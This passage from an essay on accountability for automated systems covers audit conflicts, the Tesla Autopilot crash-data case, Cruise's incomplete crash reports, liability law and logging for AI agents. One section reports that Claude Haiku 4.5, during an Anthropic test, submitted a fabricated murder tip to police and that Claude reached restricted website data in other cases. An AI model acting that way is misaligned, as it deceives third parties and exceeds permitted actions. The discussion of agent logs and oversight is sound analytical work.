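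Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, much less than the researchers estimated a proper one cost. Some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

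The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
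| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants that had kept the usual arrangement. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good result.

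Under the new arrangement, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a reduction of about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more pollution at plants that were not paying them. The false reports therefore did not come only from a few dishonest firms that the regulator could have expelled.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

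The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties, but gave other plants little reason to spend money on reducing pollution.

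### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification also hire their own auditors, with safeguards on paper that resemble Gujarat's. AI certifiers very likely feel some pressure to please their clients.

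Copying the solution would be harder. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney a couple of weeks later and compare two numbers. But two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a vendor's impact assessment was adequate, so it would be unfair to cut an auditor's pay over the difference. Repeat checks would work better on facts, such as whether the vendor ran the bias test that its records describe.

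The law also required plants in Gujarat to be audited, though around 30% of those in the experiment did not submit a report in a given year. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a company that disliked the auditor it was assigned could give up its certificate, and the companies with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. Random assignment makes more sense where the law requires an outside audit, as New York City's does for hiring tools.

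The researchers also changed several things at once, so they cannot say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They accept that the engineers who repeated the readings might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer. Certifiers with a valuable reputation may behave better than Gujarat's small audit firms, although Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight.

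Accreditation bodies could fairly easily adopt one part of the experiment by sending a second team, unannounced, to repeat part of one in five AI audits and charging all certifiers for it. They now watch auditors at work, which is less informative because the auditors know they are being watched. For Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

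### The Delve allegations

In 2026 Delve, a start-up that sold software to help companies prepare for audits, was accused of taking shortcuts that make certificates worthless. Two former Massachusetts Institute of Technology students had founded the company in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million.

An anonymous writer claiming to be a former client accused Delve of faking compliance reports and using "US-based auditors" that were fronts for foreign certification mills, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The writer also alleged that clients received identical audit reports and that Delve invented evidence of their security controls, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

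Delve's founders denied the allegations, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. This is plausible up to a point, since many small software companies have similar procedures and can sensibly start from the same policy document. A template cannot explain a record of a test or meeting that never took place, but these reports do not establish that Delve produced such records.

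Delve dropped audit firms that it considered substandard and offered clients free repeat audits, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news service. One founder, Karun Kaushik, admitted poor quality but not fraud, saying that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and several clients announced that they were moving to competitors.

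The allegations concern data security and privacy certificates and reports, including ISO 27001, not ISO/IEC 42001. They are still relevant because the two ISO standards use the same kind of audit. An AI management audit also depends heavily on policies, meeting notes and risk registers, which software can now write convincingly in minutes. An auditor who wants to know whether the vendor's staff really discussed age bias will learn more from questioning them separately than from reading the meeting notes.

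IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies could be legally liable if they relied on a certificate that turns out to be unsound. A Delve client might have unknowingly broken a contract by repeating a false assurance to its own customers. The assurance would have misled those customers, much as TÜV Rheinland's approval misled people about PIP's implants.

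### What following a framework earns in law

Some lawmakers reward companies for following a recognised framework. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence against liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The review requirement is good because it rewards companies for looking for violations. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help to prove compliance with a recognised framework, but the act does not name the standard.

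The defence would make little difference to the clerk. The Texas act prohibits AI designed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and her vendor never intended to turn away older people. A company that discriminates on purpose is also unlikely to qualify for a defence based on careful risk management. The defence could still help a large company whose managers discover that one team has broken the rules. It applies only to cases the state's attorney general brings under the act, so it would not protect a company from an ordinary discrimination lawsuit.

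The act also overrides local rules on the use of AI (Texas Legislature, 2025), so neither Houston nor Dallas could pass its own version of New York City's audit law.

Colorado has moved away from rewarding companies for following AI risk frameworks. Its 2024 AI act, since replaced, required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The act accepted ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative, so a certificate would have had fairly clear legal value.

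Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty of care, the yearly impact assessments, the risk programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The firm thinks losing the defences matters less than it seems, which is probably right because a company has less need of a defence once the duty has gone.

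Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* states that even full compliance with it is no defence under any other law. A company that breaks the new law usually gets 60 days to correct the violation before the attorney general can sue, but it gets no credit for having a certificate.

The clerk would get more from Colorado's new law than from Texas's defence. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer would have to explain in plain language what part the tool played. She could ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for a person to reconsider her application where that was commercially reasonable. The employer would have to keep its records for at least three years.

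If she sued under Colorado's discrimination law, the court would divide fault between the developer and the employer according to what each had done, which is close to the method Bovens preferred. The law also voids contract terms that make either one cover liability for the other's discrimination.

A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. A warning in the model card against rejecting unread applications would therefore help the vendor, but it might not be enough, because the vendor also configured the tool with a default cut-off that encouraged employers to reject applications unread.

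The vendor's certificate could still matter as evidence in such a case. The vendor's audit records might show that it had tested the tool carefully and told the employer about the weaknesses, which would shift fault towards the employer. But if the vendor's impact assessment had identified age bias two years earlier and nobody had acted on it, the clerk's lawyer could use the assessment to show that the vendor knew.

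## Vehicle data in court: Benavides v. Tesla

A company's records help an injured person in court only if she can obtain them. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla received the best record of a fatal crash within moments, but the victims' lawyers did not get it for five and a half years.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers within a lane and controls the car's speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone, bent down to find it and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured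 her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I was looking down." He later settled with Angulo and the Benavides Leon family, who also sued Tesla. They claimed that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers properly.

### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer compresses data on what the car's sensors detected, how the system processed it and what commands it issued into a file Tesla calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn the file into an augmented video, with the system's detections drawn over the camera footage. The car sends the file to Tesla, whose servers unpack and index it under two numbers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

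McGee's car uploaded its snapshot straight after the crash, and Tesla's servers confirmed they had received it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

About two months later, a police investigator took the car's media unit and Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, a visit one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The investigator had little choice but to ask Tesla. Fortune (2018) had reported a year before the crash that Teslas stored crash data in a format only the company could read.

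The victims' lawyers began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs, but nothing under either index number, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. It told the court in May 2024 that it had already handed over all the log data it had.

That summer the lawyers recovered the two units from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that starting it could overwrite the evidence, so he worked from a copy of its memory instead. In October he found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it in 2019.

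The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that point. She refused in April 2025 because such severe penalties require bad faith and real damage to the other side's case, and she found insufficient evidence of either. The plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She called Tesla's failure negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent to get and test the data, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

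Her decision was reasonable, because a failed index search could explain the missing file without any cover-up. But it shows how little a company risks by searching carelessly, since the company pays the costs only if somebody else finds the file. The Benavides Leon family found the file only because the police had kept the car's computer for five years.

At trial, an Autopilot software engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. In a separate Florida case about other documents, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two disclosure orders, CleanTechnica (2025) reported.

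### What the data showed about the driver, the car and the maker

The jury saw the augmented video that the hacker had made from the snapshot. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the Tahoe. The car never sounded an alarm or used its emergency brakes. At 62 mph, a car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

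| What could be seen or detected | Distance | Time before reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| The junction, by a driver watching the road | at least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| The Tahoe, by radar, according to the plaintiffs | over 350 feet | 3.8 seconds |
| A vehicle, in the video | 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
| A pedestrian, in the video | 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

Smith told jurors that the video helped Tesla because it proved that an attentive driver had time to react. The first row supports him. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. An alarm 1.9 seconds before impact might have come too late for a man reaching for the floor, so their argument depends heavily on the earlier radar detection, which came from separate log data.

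Tesla also said the detections came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and could neither brake nor steer. Jurors could not have checked this from the video alone. The emergency brakes responded only to vehicles ahead in the car's own lane, because braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and possibly other crashes. Even with the log, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched the emergency brakes off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

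Tesla also had a record of how McGee usually drove. A driver who ignores too many Autopilot warnings gets a "strikeout", which locks him out of Autopilot. McGee received 23 strikeouts in three months. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. These records count against McGee, but they also show that Tesla had evidence of his repeated misuse and let him continue.

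Tesla's messages to drivers were just as mixed. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", yet the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Tesla had claimed in an earlier commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he never read the manual. He knew he was responsible for driving, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

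In that situation, blame can fall entirely on the nearest operator, and Tesla had often defended itself successfully by blaming the driver. But Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not chosen Autopilot or accepted its warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first time the victims were outside the car.

### How $129 million became $243 million

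In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million for their pain and suffering, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and valued Angulo's losses at $70 million. Tesla owed only 33% of those sums.

| | Parents | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59.0m | $70.0m | $129.0m |
| Tesla's 33% | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
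| Punitive damages | | | $200.0m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

The drawback of dividing compensation by fault is that the other 67%, about $86 million, is owed by a private driver who is unlikely to have that much. Punitive damages, which punish Tesla rather than compensate the plaintiffs, make up more than four-fifths of what the company owes.

### Tesla's case for overturning the verdict

In a motion filed four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It said that his hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds, and that "no other car in existence" would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that even the plaintiffs' experts had accepted that he might have crashed without Autopilot.

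Tesla also argued that a car cannot be defective for lacking features that almost no car had. Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing, which restricts a system to approved roads, and only four used a camera to monitor the driver. The CT6 did not make geofencing an industry standard, but it showed that the restriction was possible. US crash investigators had also recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash, and Tesla had not responded. The jury's decision to assign Tesla 33% of the responsibility seems defensible, because the company knew where its system was unsafe and let drivers decide whether to use it there.

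Tesla's objection to the evidence about the missing data is stronger. The plaintiffs called three witnesses solely on that subject, to support punitive damages. After the jury heard them, Judge Bloom ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, because Tesla's conduct after the crash could not have caused it. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that the evidence about the data showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, told the press afterwards that she thought jurors had awarded the punitive damages partly over a "cover up". She was guessing at their reasons, but jurors may well have found it hard to set the missing data aside. If so, Tesla's negligence with the file cost it far more in punitive damages than the fees it had to pay.

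Even if the finding of liability survives, the total damages could fall substantially. Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to $127.7 million and reduce the total to $170.3 million. A cap based on the full $129 million would be $387 million, too high to reduce the award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages from exceeding compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $85.1 million.

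Tesla seeks to avoid punitive damages entirely, relying on a ruling about another death involving Autopilot. Kuntz (2025), writing for a Florida appeals court, held that the estate of the driver, Jeremy Banner, had not shown negligence serious enough to justify punitive damages.

Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

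### Records that the law requires

No law required Tesla to make the snapshot. US rules cover a simpler device, the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator data around a crash. A carmaker that installs one must make sure investigators can buy a tool to read it. The recorder's data would have confirmed that McGee was accelerating but would not have shown what the cameras detected.

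UN Regulation 157 goes further for cars that drive themselves in a lane while the driver does something else. Dozens of countries apply it, though not the United States. These cars must carry a data storage system for automated driving, which logs a date, a time and a reason whenever one of these things happens:

- the system switches on or off, or the driver overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over
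- the car begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or starts to bring itself to a safe stop
- the car detects a collision
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

The regulation sets no single storage period. A note to it refers to national rules that call for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, after which new entries replace the oldest. National law determines who may see the log, but anyone with that right can read it through a standard socket in the car, using instructions the manufacturer must provide. The log must also survive a serious crash. With such a log, the Florida investigator would not have needed Tesla's technician.

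The log would not have replaced the snapshot, though, because it is meant to establish whether the human or the system was driving and contains no camera images or detections. The regulation also doesn't cover driver assistance like Autopilot, where the human is supposed to be driving all the time. That exclusion is hard to justify after *Benavides*, since shared control leads to the most disputes about who was in control.

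The United States relies more on reports. Since 2021, the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has had a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was on within the previous 30 seconds. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also removed the need to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed away. Companies now have to report these crashes only if someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates.

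McGee's crash would still qualify because someone died. But the order calls for a form, and the underlying data stays with the company. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the form confidential, including the software version and the description of what happened. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

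### What Cruise left out

A company that holds the data can also report a crash misleadingly. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators that day, they played a video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and a follow-up report ten days later. California's motor vehicle department heard about the dragging from another agency, asked for the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

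Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. The penalties came from three authorities:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, for a false report | $500,000 |

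The total of about $2.1 million was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did Cruise much more harm. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. California had this power because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Tesla needed no such permit to sell McGee a car with Autopilot, so the Florida victims had to rely on a lawsuit.

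### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU is about to make such lawsuits easier. Its Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it requires an injured person to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

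Software now counts as a product, including an AI system that a customer uses over the internet. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that it introduces through an update, or that it could have fixed with a security update.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to present the data in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The defendant can then try to prove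 otherwise.

Suppose McGee's crash happened in Germany in 2028, in a new car with the same system. The bystanders would ask for the snapshot, and Tesla would search its index and find nothing. Under the directive, a careless failure to disclose would be enough for the presumption. The bystanders would not have to prove bad faith, the requirement that defeated the plaintiffs' request in Florida. The directive's rule is better for lost data because it gives the company a reason to search properly and still lets it defend the product.

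But a defendant only has to disclose evidence "at its disposal". If Tesla said that the car had never sent a snapshot, the bystanders would need to show that it had, and in Florida the proof was on a chip that the police happened to keep. Greentheonly says he could not extract the data from a newer Tesla because the company has tightened access. Without the chip, the bystanders would need another part of the directive, which lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided that the claimant shows a defect is likely. McGee's strikeouts and the manual's warning about suitable roads might be enough to show that.

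If the snapshot turned up before trial, as it did in Florida, a court would probably have no reason to presume anything. Tesla could also use part of its argument about the technology of 2019. The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but not merely because its competitors sold similar cars.

Under the directive, a driver's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured bystander. On the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would owe the full $129 million instead of 33% of it, and could then try to recover part from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering, so Tesla would probably owe much less overall. The victims would still be better protected if the driver could not pay.

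None of this would help the payroll clerk, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not discrimination alone. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled much of that gap by covering claims based on fault, including discrimination in hiring. Courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty if it refused. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. In Europe the clerk will have to rely on discrimination law and on whatever records the AI Act makes her employer and its vendor keep.

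## Logs and incident reports for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, such as a web browser or an email account. It can contact hundreds of strangers in an hour, and they may be unable to tell whose agent it is, or even that it is an AI agent. If it does harm, the best evidence of who was responsible is usually a log that its owner holds, just as Tesla held the crash data.

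### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no such description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

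Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", the company later acknowledged. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates when the tip arrived and when people learned of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the tip |
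|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovered it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

The police did not notice the tip until Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

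For most of that time, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip. The last nine days are harder to excuse. Anthropic said it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review, which is a sensible approach to a complicated failure. But it could have phoned the police to warn them that a tip in a murder case might be false, and then finished the review.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers other cases, including some in which Claude reached data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It rated the real-world impact of the cases as "minimal", but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the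 names readers have to rely on Anthropic's own rating. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police spoke publicly.

Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic changed:

- It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
- It moved some evaluations that had used public websites offline and stopped others.
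- It built a tool to block such actions.
- It began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. The new tool blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tested it, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Cutting off internet access is the more convincing measure because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a model will do.

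### What an agent's log has to hold

To assign responsibility for an agent's action, an investigator needs to know what people told the agent to do, what they allowed it to do and what it did. The table compares this information with what the public knows about the Philadelphia tip. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as an instruction to submit a form.

| Record | What it helps to settle | The Philadelphia tip |
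|---|---|---|
| Instruction, and who gave it | Whether the agent disobeyed or the instruction was careless | Public in part; press reports do not name the author |
| Model version | Whose model acted, and whether it has changed since | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Permissions | Whether the agent should have been able to act at all | It could submit forms on live websites |
| Tool calls | What the agent did, and when | One form, at 11:27 p.m. |
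| Results | What happened outside | The tip reached the police site and went to spam |
| Human approvals | Who could have stopped it | None reported |
| Owner of the account | Whom an outsider can contact | The model left no name or contact details |

Three people could be at fault here: whoever wrote instructions that did not mention forms, whoever let the test run on live websites, and whoever should have been watching. The problem of many hands can therefore arise inside a single company, over a single form. Anthropic as an organisation is plainly answerable to the police, but without the names in its internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether it has also worked out who inside the company was responsible.

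Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though further analysis may change this view. The police got a false witness statement either way, but the cause matters for preventing another one. If the model took the form for an exercise, clearer instructions might be enough, but a model that was willing to deceive would need different training.

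### A log that reveals changes

A log is poor evidence if its owner can rewrite it without being detected. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a design that makes rewriting detectable. Software attached to the model's training, release and use sends each event to a shared log. People can add entries to this log but should not change existing ones. Auditors can search it by model, dataset or release.

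Human decisions go into the same log as technical events. For each approval or safety-rule waiver, the log records the name of the person who made it, the reason and any conditions. An organisation could require an approval to appear in the log before any release entry. This improves on the usual arrangement, in which the approval is in someone's email and the release is recorded in an engineering system.

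The protection against rewriting comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long when written out. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. In the log, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before:

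hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(content of entry *n* + hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the payroll clerk's employer uses an agent to screen applications. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00. HR manager tells the agent to reject scores below 60 | START | 7c1f |
| 2 | 09:04. Agent rejects applicant 4127, application unread | 7c1f | e40a |
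| 3 | 09:05. Agent emails the rejection to applicant 4127 | e40a | 2b9d |

After the clerk complains, someone changes entry 2 to "Recruiter reads application 4127 and rejects it", which would shift the blame to the recruiter. An auditor's program recalculates the hash of entry 2 as 91d3 and reports a mismatch, because the log has e40a. If the forger also changes the hash in entry 2 to 91d3, the program finds the mismatch at entry 3, which still gives e40a as the previous hash.

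A forger who controls the whole log can also recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. Entry 3 might then end in 5a77, and the forged chain would be consistent. The auditor can catch this only if someone outside the company has kept the original final hash, 2b9d. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service, or having a neutral party run the log. One of these safeguards seems essential for an employer that might be sued over the log.

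The chain does not reveal decisions that were never logged. Suppose the HR manager had raised the cut-off from 50 to 60 the day before, and nobody logged it. No later hash depends on the missing entry, so all three entries pass the check. By contrast, an auditor would detect the later removal of entry 2, because entry 3 refers to its hash. Rechecking the chain cannot on its own confirm that nobody has cut the log short, contrary to what Ojewale and colleagues write, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain after someone deletes entry 3. An outside copy of the final hash would expose that deletion too.

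The best way to check an agent's log for omissions is to compare it with records that other people hold, such as the clerk's rejection email or the tip the Philadelphia police received. If either has no matching entry in the log, the log is incomplete.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that the design works with common AI software. A developer can attach it to a training run with a few lines of code, and managers can record approvals without touching the code. A checking function reports how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch is. The paper contains no measurements of speed or storage, and no test of whether the log helps investigators reach better conclusions. It concentrates on how organisations build and release models, so an agent's log would need additional fields for its permissions and tool calls.

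Even a complete log shows the order of events but not their causes. In the paper's example, a bank chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version was in use and who approved it, but the bank would still have to find out why the chatbot gave that advice.

### Identifiers that lead to an owner

Outsiders can use a log only if they know whose log to ask for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers. These would show a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI, and could link to information about the agent and the people behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) adds proof of permission, building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies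 the agent, and a third shows that the user authorised the agent and states the limits of that permission.

Even if Anthropic had not yet noticed the problem, the Philadelphia site could have used such an identifier to recognise that the tip came from an AI and reject it automatically, or the police could have used it to call Anthropic in July.

The main objection to identifiers is that a dishonest owner would leave them off. A website could refuse agents without one, but an agent can be hard to distinguish from a person using a browser. The police, for example, cannot require every visitor to their website to prove who they are, because some witnesses will only come forward anonymously. Identifiers are therefore more useful against careless owners than against criminals. They would still cover many agents, since companies like Anthropic have no wish to hide which agents are theirs.

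Identifiers tied to a named person would also let websites track what that person's agents do. Private users would be better served by an identifier that shows only the company providing the agent. That company would know the customer's name and disclose it when a court or regulator required it. A business should have less privacy, and its identifier could directly identify a responsible manager.

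### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools.

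The Act leaves most of a log's contents open. Article 12 sets a minimum only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. Naming the person who checked the result helps assign responsibility, and it is a pity that a hiring agent's log does not have to do so. The clerk's employer could comply without recording who gave the agent its instructions.

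Six months is also short. The clerk might need that long just to find out that software had rejected her, and the victims in *Benavides* needed data that was more than five years old. The provider has to keep its technical file for ten years, so an investigator in 2030 might have a full description of how the system was supposed to work but no record of what it did. Longer storage reduces privacy, but the owner could at least keep the entries about any decision that someone has disputed.

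### Deadlines for reporting incidents

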